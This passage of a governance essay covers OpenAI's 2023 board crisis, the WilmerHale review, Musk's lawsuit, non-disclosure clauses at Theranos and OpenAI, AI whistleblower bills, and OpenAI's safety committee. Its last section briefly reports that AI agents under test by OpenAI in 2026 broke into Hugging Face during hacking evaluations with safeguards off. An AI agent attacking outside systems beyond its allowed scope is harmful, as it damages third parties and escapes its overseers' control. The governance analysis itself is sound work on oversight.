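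Press accounts disagree about what Sutskever was referring to when he used the phrase "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* applies it to his call for Altman's return, while Wang connects it to the dismissal. In both accounts, he saw his choice as risky.

### The missing reasons

The directors never published the evidence behind the phrase "not consistently candid". Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what it meant, and employees were in the same position. An internal memo obtained by Axios ruled out "malfeasance", which may have calmed fears of a financial scandal but also made the dismissal look harder to justify. By 22 November news reports were linking the dismissal to a secret research project called Q*. Employees had to decide whether to support a leader they knew without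 being able to check the accusation against him, and most had money at stake.

The directors had understandable reasons for their silence. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, who was now running the company, and publishing them could have exposed her as the source. Toner also testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", according to the Associated Press. A pattern is hard to summarise in a press release, and each example may look trivial on its own.

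The directors could still have said more. They had learned of the ChatGPT launch and the Startup Fund independently of Murati, and two short factual sentences about those incidents would have given employees something to assess and Altman a chance to respond. Toner first described both incidents in detail in May 2024, when the board that had acted on them no longer existed. At the trial two years later, Altman spoke of "misunderstandings", said "I was not trying to deceive the board," and called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal".

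By staying silent, the directors also lost the support of their interim chief executive, Murati. She had supplied much of their evidence, yet Fortune (2023) describes her moving to rehire Altman within the same five days. During this time, Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The directors evidently had no firm commitment from her to defend the decision in public, which made it hard for them to tell the staff that people inside the company shared their concerns.

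### The WilmerHale review

The investigation that Altman accepted as part of his return began on 8 December 2023. Taylor and Summers made up the board committee in charge of it and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors and OpenAI's executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board.

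WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman had led to the dismissal. It also found that the directors' announcement "accurately recounted" their decision and their reasons for it. This second finding confirms that the directors gave their real reasons, but not that Altman had misled them.

The lawyers found that the decision did not arise from concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances or its statements to investors, customers or partners. This finding is consistent with the earlier disputes over GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board if the directors objected to being misinformed about safety reviews but did not think that any particular model was dangerous. After stepping down from the board, Toner similarly wrote on X that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the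 directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". The directors did not issue a halt order in November 2023, so the episode tested whether they could dismiss a chief executive they did not trust. A board that tried to stop a specific model would have to make a different case.

WilmerHale criticised the directors for moving on a shortened timetable, giving no advance notice to important stakeholders, making no full inquiry and not letting Altman respond to their concerns. The directors expected the dismissal to reduce internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the review had also found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman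 rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

OpenAI has published only the summary. It contains no finding on whether Altman told directors the truth about the Deployment Safety Board, the Startup Fund or anything else, and it quotes none of the 30,000 documents. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that many employees and executives had been surprised that there was no written report. Altman recalled that the directors who joined afterwards heard the details in oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this.

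The review may also not have been fully independent. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, and Altman had publicly thanked both for putting "their lives on hold" to help during the crisis. They would have found it awkward to conclude that his return was a mistake. But the summary confirms that the old board had the right to act and chose its words accurately, neither of which was needed simply to exonerate Altman. The new board also adopted some sensible changes, including a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Such a hotline would have given Murati another way to reach the directors in 2022.

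### Was the structure or the execution at fault?

One explanation for the reversal is that OpenAI's structure could not work as its founders intended. The nonprofit's directors had formal control of the company, but the company needed Microsoft's computers, investors' money and employees who held valuable shares. Any decision that threatened all of these at once would meet the same resistance. On this view, the directors could exercise their control only when it did not conflict with the company's commercial interests.

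Many participants blame the directors instead. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever, who had helped bring it about, told the court that his colleagues had rushed the process, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". A more careful board might have put Altman on leave during an inquiry, shown him the allegations, secured a successor who would defend the decision and called Nadella the day before announcing it. These steps would probably have prevented some of the panic.

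But each of these steps would have given Altman more time to respond, and the directors had a reason to act quickly. Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman because he expected him to suppress the discussion. An inquiry lasting several weeks would also have kept the share sale in doubt throughout, and Microsoft's offer might have arrived before the directors had finished their interviews. Better preparation could have persuaded more employees that the directors were right, but it would not have given the directors any computers or compensated the staff for a failed share sale.

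Supporters of Altman explain the episode more simply, saying that the directors were wrong and the staff corrected them. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed a misapplication of effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources, many of whose members worry about advanced AI. He wrote that the directors could have set back "the tremendous benefits of artificial intelligence". The employees worked with Altman every day, while Toner and McCauley saw him mainly at board meetings. Taylor, who has chaired the board since, testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". If nearly everyone who knows a chief executive well wants to keep him, outside directors should at least ask what they have missed.

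This is a fair challenge to the directors' judgement, but it does not make the staff a reliable check on a board. Most employees had not seen Sutskever's memo and could not know what Altman had told directors in private, so they could judge his leadership much better than his candour with the board. Staff who can reverse a mistaken dismissal in this way can reverse a sound one just as easily. Those who owned shares had a financial reason to do so in either case, because they would have lost money if the dismissal had gone ahead.

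The poor preparation probably explains why the directors lost within five days. It explains less convincingly why they lost at all, since the share sale, Microsoft's position and the staff's freedom to leave would have existed however carefully the board had prepared. This is a judgement that can't be tested. Of the four conditions, the directors most clearly failed the last, because they did not stay in office long enough to see their decision hold. They also depended on Murati to carry out the transition, and she did not want it to last.

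### What the court decided

Musk's lawsuit produced most of the new evidence about these events, but the court did not rule on them. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She dismissed the claims.

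The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for his three claims as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury found that any harm to him had occurred before those dates. Musk had argued that he didn't understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to the company to know much earlier.

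The jury therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued in its defence. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, after all three cut-off dates, and the legality of the dismissal was not one of the claims. Lawyers had questioned witnesses about it mainly to attack or defend Altman's credibility. The verdict supports neither Altman nor the former directors in their dispute over the dismissal.

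A ruling for Musk could have changed OpenAI's governance directly, because he had asked the court to remove Altman from the leadership and undo the 2025 restructuring. That restructuring turned the for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

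Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court. (The appeal there that IBTimes Australia reported later in 2026 is in a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.) His chances look modest because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. Unless he succeeds, his case will not settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke the charitable trust that its directors had a duty to protect.

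## Non-disclosure clauses at Theranos and OpenAI

OpenAI's outside directors relied heavily on Sutskever and Murati for their evidence about Altman, but any of the company's hundreds of other staff might have known something the board needed to hear. Like most technology staff, they worked under non-disclosure clauses, which are contract terms that forbid sharing confidential information. These clauses rarely forbid staff to tell the company's own directors. Other things made it harder for staff to speak to directors at OpenAI and at Theranos, a blood-testing start-up whose founder went to prison for fraud.

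### What the clause can forbid

An employee owes the employer a duty of confidence even without a written clause. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarizes case law, and American judges often follow it. It forbids agents, including employees, to pass on confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's. The information belongs to the company, which the board directs, so an engineer who tells a director in good faith that a model has failed a safety test is giving the company its own information.

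The *Restatement* also describes a duty for employees to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to their work or that they know the employer would want. In 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held, in a lawsuit over sexual harassment at McDonald's, that corporate officers must report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. But most employees can meet their duty by telling a manager, which does not guarantee that the information reaches the directors.

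The duty to pass on facts ends when doing so would breach a stronger duty to somebody else. For example, if a chip supplier shares an unreleased design with an AI company, its contract may allow only named engineers to see it, and a director who isn't on the list has no automatic right to it. A director who also works for a competitor is another difficult case. So is a board observer, such as the one Microsoft gained after November 2023, because an observer attends meetings but is not a director.

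A badly drafted non-disclosure clause can make employees unsure whether they may talk to directors, even where the law leaves little doubt. If a clause allows disclosure only to people with "a need to know", a junior researcher has to guess whether directors qualify. The researcher could ask the company's lawyers, but they usually report to the chief executive. Companies could easily remove the doubt by adding one sentence to every employment contract, stating that nothing in the contract restricts communication with a director.

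A non-disparagement clause is broader in one respect, because it forbids criticism of the company even when the facts are public. Truth is a defence to defamation, but not normally to breach of such a clause. Exit agreements often include these clauses. Whether a critical letter to a director would be a breach depends on the clause's wording, and a former employee with a lot to lose may not want to risk sending one.

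### Separated teams at Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at age 19. She said its devices could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The journalist John Carreyrou exposed the company's problems in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2015, and his book *Bad Blood* (2018) is the main source on how the company worked internally.

Theranos used confidentiality agreements heavily, but Carreyrou's account suggests that dividing up the work did more to keep people ignorant. Holmes discouraged the engineers who built the device from talking directly to the chemists who developed the tests, although each group needed the other to find out why a result was wrong. Later, the clinical laboratory was split between two rooms, one with ordinary commercial analysers and the other, which staff called Normandy, with Theranos's own Edison machines. Carreyrou reports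 that a state inspector who visited in late 2013 saw only the room with the commercial analysers.

Theranos had competitors and one or two unpatented processes to protect, so some of this secrecy was reasonable. AI companies have a stronger case for secrecy, because a thief who copies a model's trained parameters gets most of the value of the work. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun restricting discussion of some projects to staff with clearance for them. Such rules make theft harder, but they also mean that an engineer who sees an alarming result cannot easily tell whether another team has already explained or fixed it, and few people want to approach a board member with incomplete information.

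A director can have the same difficulty. Avie Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, joined Theranos's board in 2006 and began to doubt its revenue forecasts. According to Carreyrou, he repeatedly asked to see the contracts with drug companies that the forecasts depended on, and was told that lawyers were still reviewing them. When he took his doubts to the chairman, Donald Lucas, he learned that Holmes wanted him to resign. He left in 2007. Tevanian had a legal right to see the contracts, but if a company refuses such a request, the director has to sue, and few directors would do that over sales contracts.

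Theranos also used secrecy to keep its partners from examining its technology. The pharmacy chain Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, to assess the technology before offering Theranos's tests in its shops. Carreyrou writes that Theranos would not let Hunter see its laboratory, and that Walgreens executives went ahead partly because they feared losing the deal to a rival. A Theranos director who was reassured by the Walgreens contract would have been relying on a check that had not taken place.

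### Holmes keeps her job in 2008

Theranos's board did receive one serious early warning from inside the company. In March 2008, by Carreyrou's account, the head of sales, Todd Surdey, and the general counsel, Michael Esquivel, told a director, Tom Brodeen, that the revenue forecasts had little basis. Brodeen told Lucas, and the four outside directors met in Lucas's office while Holmes waited outside. They agreed to replace her as chief executive, with Brodeen filling in until they found a successor.

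They then called Holmes in to tell her. Over about two hours, she admitted there had been problems, promised to be more open and persuaded them to let her stay. Within weeks she dismissed Surdey and Esquivel.

This account depends on what participants remembered years later. If it is right, the non-disclosure clauses did not stop two executives from warning Theranos's board. The directors had the votes to remove Holmes and had decided to do so, but changed their minds because of one conversation with her. WilmerHale later criticised OpenAI's directors for giving Altman no chance to respond. Theranos's directors gave Holmes that chance but apparently decided to keep her before checking her answers. After hearing her response, they could have adjourned for a week and read the contracts that Tevanian had asked for.

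The directors also failed to protect the people who had warned them. They could have let Holmes stay on the condition that she not dismiss either man for a year without the board's consent. This would have protected both men and kept the directors' best source of information inside the company. After the two men were dismissed, any colleague who knew why had a strong reason to say nothing.

A later board could not even have repeated the attempt. In December 2013, according to Carreyrou, Holmes pushed through a resolution that gave each of her shares 100 votes, which gave her 99.7% of the voting rights. She could then have removed any director who opposed her. George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who joined the board in 2011, said in a later deposition, "We never took any votes at Theranos. It was pointless."

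In March 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws against deceiving investors, accused Holmes of fraud. She settled without admitting or denying the allegations, giving up her voting control, paying a $500,000 penalty and accepting a ten-year ban on serving as a director or officer of a public company.

### Tyler Shultz warns his grandfather

George Shultz's grandson Tyler went to work at Theranos in 2013, soon after university. He noticed that repeated Edison tests of the same blood sample could give very different results, and he thought the company was discarding inconvenient data. Early in 2014 he described the company's quality checks to New York State's health department under a false name, and an official replied that they amounted to cheating. In April he emailed his concerns to Holmes. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, replied scornfully, and Tyler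 resigned.

Tyler Shultz told his grandfather George, a Theranos director, what he had seen. Erika Cheung, who had also worked in the laboratory and left at about the same time, told George what she had seen too. Very few employees have such easy access to a director, and no contract prevented the conversation. But George Shultz trusted Holmes, who had assured him that the technology worked, and he took her side.

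Hindsight makes it easy to judge George Shultz harshly. He was in his nineties and had no training in laboratory medicine, and most of his fellow directors were retired politicians, diplomats or military commanders. He had to choose between believing a recent graduate and believing a chief executive whom much of the business press admired. But he could have tested the company's claims without settling the science himself, by asking for a few dozen volunteers to give blood to Theranos and to a hospital laboratory on the same day and then comparing the results. The test would have cost very little, and he would have learned a good deal if Holmes had refused.

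The legal pressure began a year later, after Tyler Shultz had spoken to Carreyrou. In the spring of 2015, he went to his grandfather's house to discuss the matter and found two of Theranos's lawyers with a temporary restraining order and a summons. They accused him of revealing trade secrets and wanted him to identify the newspaper's other sources. He refused to sign what they gave him, and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Cheung received a letter threatening a lawsuit.

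Theranos used its confidentiality agreements against people who had talked to a journalist, but not against anyone for talking to a director. Most employees would not notice the distinction. Someone who sees a former colleague facing ruinous legal costs learns that it is dangerous to discuss the company's problems, and is unlikely to look up how agency law treats a letter to the board before deciding whether to write one.

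Holmes testified at her trial in 2021 that Theranos had been protecting trade secrets, but that she regretted how it had handled the newspaper's inquiries. Despite the threat, Cheung had complained to a federal regulator in September 2015. Her complaint led to an inspection, and in January 2016 the regulator announced that practices at Theranos's California laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. The inspectors understood laboratories and could demand records, while George Shultz, who had heard the concerns over dinner, had neither that expertise nor that power.

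### Going directly to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company's human resources department gave him a formal warning for sending an internal memo to a couple of board members. He had written the memo about OpenAI's security, which he considered far too weak to keep a foreign state from stealing its secrets. He sent it to the board members after a serious security incident, and he said the company's leadership was unhappy that he did.

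OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He replied that he had only sent three outside researchers a planning document, after removing anything sensitive. He also claimed the company had told him that it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims.

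Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissal is right. The reprimand matters more than the dismissal for the board's access to information. If OpenAI did reprimand an employee for sending directors a security memo, it punished him for a report that a non-disclosure clause does not forbid. The directors who received the memo could have asked for a written assurance that its author would not be penalized, and checked a few months later that he hadn't been.

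Employees who object inside the company, without going to the board, can face similar uncertainty. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, point out that hardly anyone in her position could prove retaliation. An employer with a good reason for a dismissal may also find it hard to prove that the timing was a coincidence, and in both cases colleagues see someone object and then leave.

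Executives may not pass on the warnings they receive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that *The New York Times* reported that month that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' concerns about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that included a lifelong non-disparagement clause and forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. In its documents, the company told them that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI that they had already earned.

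Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for a promise of silence, and those who refuse simply don't get it. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. Piper also reported that the documents let the company exclude former staff from share sales, which is nearly as bad as cancelling their shares when the company is private.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in 2024. Sayidali and colleagues put his vested equity at nearly $2 million. He expected to lose it, but the company backed down after the press reports.

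Altman responded on X the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He said the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed while running the company.

OpenAI had never carried out its threat to cancel equity, but that probably matters little to a departing employee. Suppose someone with $2 million of equity thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will cancel it. Their expected loss from refusing to sign is $100,000, and for most people the risk feels worse than that, because the equity is most of what they own. The employee also couldn't know about the company's record, since everyone who had signed had promised not to talk about it.

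On 22 May, Piper published a second article, based on leaked documents, about who had signed the papers. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the holding company that manages the equity, and these gave OpenAI wide powers to take the equity back. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then head of human resources, had signed the letters that told departing staff about the 60-day deadline. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreements. Kwon told *Vox* that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and that the delay was his responsibility.

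Altman's signature shows that he had the opportunity to know about the powers, but he may not have read them or known how the human resources department was using them, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. If he did not know, the directors had even less chance of hearing about the lifelong demand OpenAI was making of its former staff. A board that asks once a year for the company's standard employment and exit contracts would find a term like this in an afternoon.

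On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement clauses, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Former employees still had to keep confidential information secret.

It is hard to say how much the agreements kept from OpenAI's directors. No former employee has publicly said that the clause stopped them from writing to the board. Its effect was more likely indirect. Former employees can usually speak more freely than staff because they can't be fired, so outside directors who hear little from executives may learn a lot from them. McCauley, Toner and D'Angelo could have asked to interview everyone who resigned from a safety team, but until May 2024 a former employee would have had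 reason to think that an honest answer could cost them a fortune.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories objected that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because these protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. The four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

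The letter set out four principles for AI companies to accept. Under one, companies would give staff a way to raise concerns about risks anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Under the others, they would stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over such risks, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed.

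The last request is the most contentious. A company cannot easily plan its work if any employee may publish its secrets after deciding that the internal process has failed. An employee who is wrong about a danger can do real harm, and published details of a model's weaknesses may help people misuse it. These are good reasons to make public disclosure a last resort, but they do not count against reporting to the board, which keeps the information inside the company. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and pointed to the new board's anonymous hotline.

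### The complaint to the SEC and Rule 21F-17

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the same agreements.

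The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011. The rule forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law, and it expressly covers enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to do so. It makes an exception for some information that lawyers hold about their clients.

The SEC does not have to show that anyone kept quiet. Its first case under the rule, in 2015, concerned the engineering company KBR, which had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be dismissed for discussing them without the legal department's approval. The SEC found no one whom the warning had silenced, but KBR paid $130,000 and changed the wording. The rule also applies to private companies, so OpenAI's private ownership was no defence. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because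 its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. These fines are small for a company worth billions, but having to rewrite the contracts may matter more.

The rule is much less useful to someone worried about an AI model. It protects communication about a possible securities violation, and building a dangerous model is not one. A researcher would need to connect the danger to something the company told investors. If the company said it tested every model before release and then skipped the tests, the researcher could report a misleading statement. If it had made no such promise, or had openly described its testing as minimal, the researcher might have nothing to report to the SEC, even if the model was more dangerous.

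Holmes's trial had a similar outcome. In January 2022 the jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the counts that concerned patients, although the patients had received the unreliable results. The acquittals reflect the evidence the jury heard about her intentions, and other laws protect patients. But a whistleblower at Theranos would have found securities law easier to use when talking about the money than when talking about the patients.

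The rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it does not cover reports to directors. Retaliation law has a similar gap. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does cover internal reports of fraud, but mainly at publicly traded companies. An employee of a private AI company who wants federal protection therefore has some reason to go to the regulator before telling the board, even when the board could fix the problem sooner.

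California law fills part of the gap by protecting employees who report a suspected legal violation to someone at the company with authority to investigate it. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, adds protection for some reports of catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which employees SB 53 covers.

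### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill went to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and the House of Representatives has a matching bill. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office argued that AI companies' severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage current and former staff from going to the government.

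The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security vulnerability, such as a lapse that could let a foreign organisation steal AI technology, or an "AI violation". An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief that what they reported was true.

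*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), describes how a claim under the bill would work. The initiative supports the bill and wants to strengthen it. Employees would have to show only that their report contributed to their dismissal or other punishment. Those who won could get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation. Employees could not sign these rights away, and an employer could not enforce a non-disclosure clause against someone who had made a protected report.

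Unlike Rule 21F-17, the bill would protect some reports made inside the company. A whistleblower could report to a supervisor, or to another employee they believe has authority to investigate or end the misconduct. An outside director has that authority but is not an employee in the ordinary sense. Unless the bill named directors, a court might have to decide whether it covers a report directly to the board.

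The table compares three reports that someone at a private AI company might make.

| Report | Can a contract forbid it now? | Federal protection from retaliation now | Protection under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a director, about a dangerous model | Normally not | None specific to AI safety | Probably, if a director counts as someone with authority to investigate |
| To the SEC, about misleading investors | No, because of Rule 21F-17 | Yes, under the Dodd-Frank Act | Yes, if it also concerns an AI violation or vulnerability |
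| To a journalist, about a dangerous but legal model | Usually, if the facts are confidential | None specific to AI safety | No |

The words "failure to appropriately respond" may cause the most trouble. Gitau and colleagues object that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that no comparable federal law requires this. An employer could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. The wording also discourages early reports. If a researcher tells a director about a danger on the day she discovers it, the company has had no time to act, so it may not yet have failed to respond appropriately. She would be safer waiting until her managers had ignored the problem, but by then the directors might have lost their chance to stop the training run.

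Some limit of this kind is defensible, because frontier AI researchers constantly discuss possible dangers and companies do not want every disagreement over a test result to become a legal dispute. But the requirement that the danger be "substantial and specific" already excludes vague worries, and federal employees have worked under that standard for decades.

Gitau and colleagues want a ban on discouraging protected reports, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The current bill lets employees resist enforcement of a contract after they have reported, which helps those who already know the law but does little for someone who believes a frightening exit agreement and never reports anything. Under Rule 21F-17, the SEC could act against KBR's wording before it had harmed anyone, and a similar ban would let a regulator do the same with an AI company's contracts.

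The bill is also unclear about equity, which OpenAI used as a threat. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year and spends a year out of work. Double back pay would be $600,000, but she might also have had $2 million in unvested shares. Courts have not settled whether a wrongly dismissed employee can recover such shares, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention them explicitly. For senior staff, who usually know the most about a project, recovering shares may matter more than back pay.

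The bill might also fail to protect outside testers, because they normally work for an independent testing organisation and have no employment contract with the AI company. AI companies often let these organisations examine a model before release, and the testers may discover that a company has reported its results selectively. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had a similar gap. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Act, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

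The bill has considerable support but has moved slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had endorsed it by June 2025. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

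A separate discussion draft from June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that its sponsors later split the draft into several bills and moved its safety provisions to the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's list of that bill's main duties includes publishing information about frontier models, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and accepting outside review, but not protecting whistleblowers.

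Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Representative Lori Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the whistleblower bill's six original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so it could well return under the new majority. Until Congress passes it or something similar, an employee of a private AI company who tells a director about a dangerous but legal project must rely mainly on state law and the directors' willingness to protect their source.

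## OpenAI's safety committee and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a group of directors who oversee model safety and can veto releases. Employees can bring it a warning that executives have not acted on. OpenAI created the committee after the 2023 board crisis, and its hardest year so far was 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused training more than once and cancelled a release. It has published a good deal about the agents, but very little about what the committee knew or decided.

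### From giving advice to delaying releases

OpenAI announced the first version of the committee in May 2024, soon after the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), its members included Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and send recommendations to the full board. The committee could only advise, and Altman was helping to assess safety at the company he ran as chief executive.

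OpenAI's board reorganized its safety committee in September 2024. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman served with him, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. The committee could oversee the safety evaluations of major models and delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

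A year later, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the plan in return for a list of commitments. The committee stayed with the nonprofit's board. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This gives a director who votes for an expensive delay a good defence if an investor objects.

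Delaware's attorney general said the committee would be able to stop the release of a new product. But Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of the company "is illusory", because nobody had seen the nonprofit impose its values on the for-profit.

### Can the committee stop a training run?

The most detailed public text on the safety committee's powers is a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). It cites a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that made the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the companies it controls, "with respect to model development and deployment". The for-profit company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety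 and security. The memorandum also lets the committee demand extra safeguards, "up to and including" a halt to a model's release, and it can do so after the model has met the company's own risk thresholds.

Whether these powers cover training depends on which wording is used. "Model development" plainly includes training. Deciding to start a large training run, or to let agents work inside the company with little supervision, looks like an action on safety and security. "Deployment" could also include internal deployment. On these readings, the company would need the committee's approval for all of these activities.

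The narrower reading rests on the phrase "up to and including", which normally introduces the most drastic step available. The memorandum gives halting a release as that step and never mentions halting a training run. It also says the approval right should be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the practice OpenAI had publicly described was reviewing launches. An executive who wanted to continue a training run could reasonably argue that the committee may criticise it but not stop it.

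The board's resolution and the contract with the committee might settle the question, but neither is public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant wording of the contract. It points out that OpenAI has never explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The public wording clearly gives the committee the power to halt a release, but its power to halt anything earlier is disputed, and that dispute could delay the directors' response in an emergency.

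Even under the broader reading, training and testing are harder for the directors to oversee than a release. A release has a date, so everyone knows when to ask for approval, but training and testing involve hundreds of smaller decisions, and none of them needs to reach the directors unless a rule lists the ones that do. Such a rule might require approval before staff test a model's hacking ability with its usual safeguards switched off, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

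### What the committee can find out

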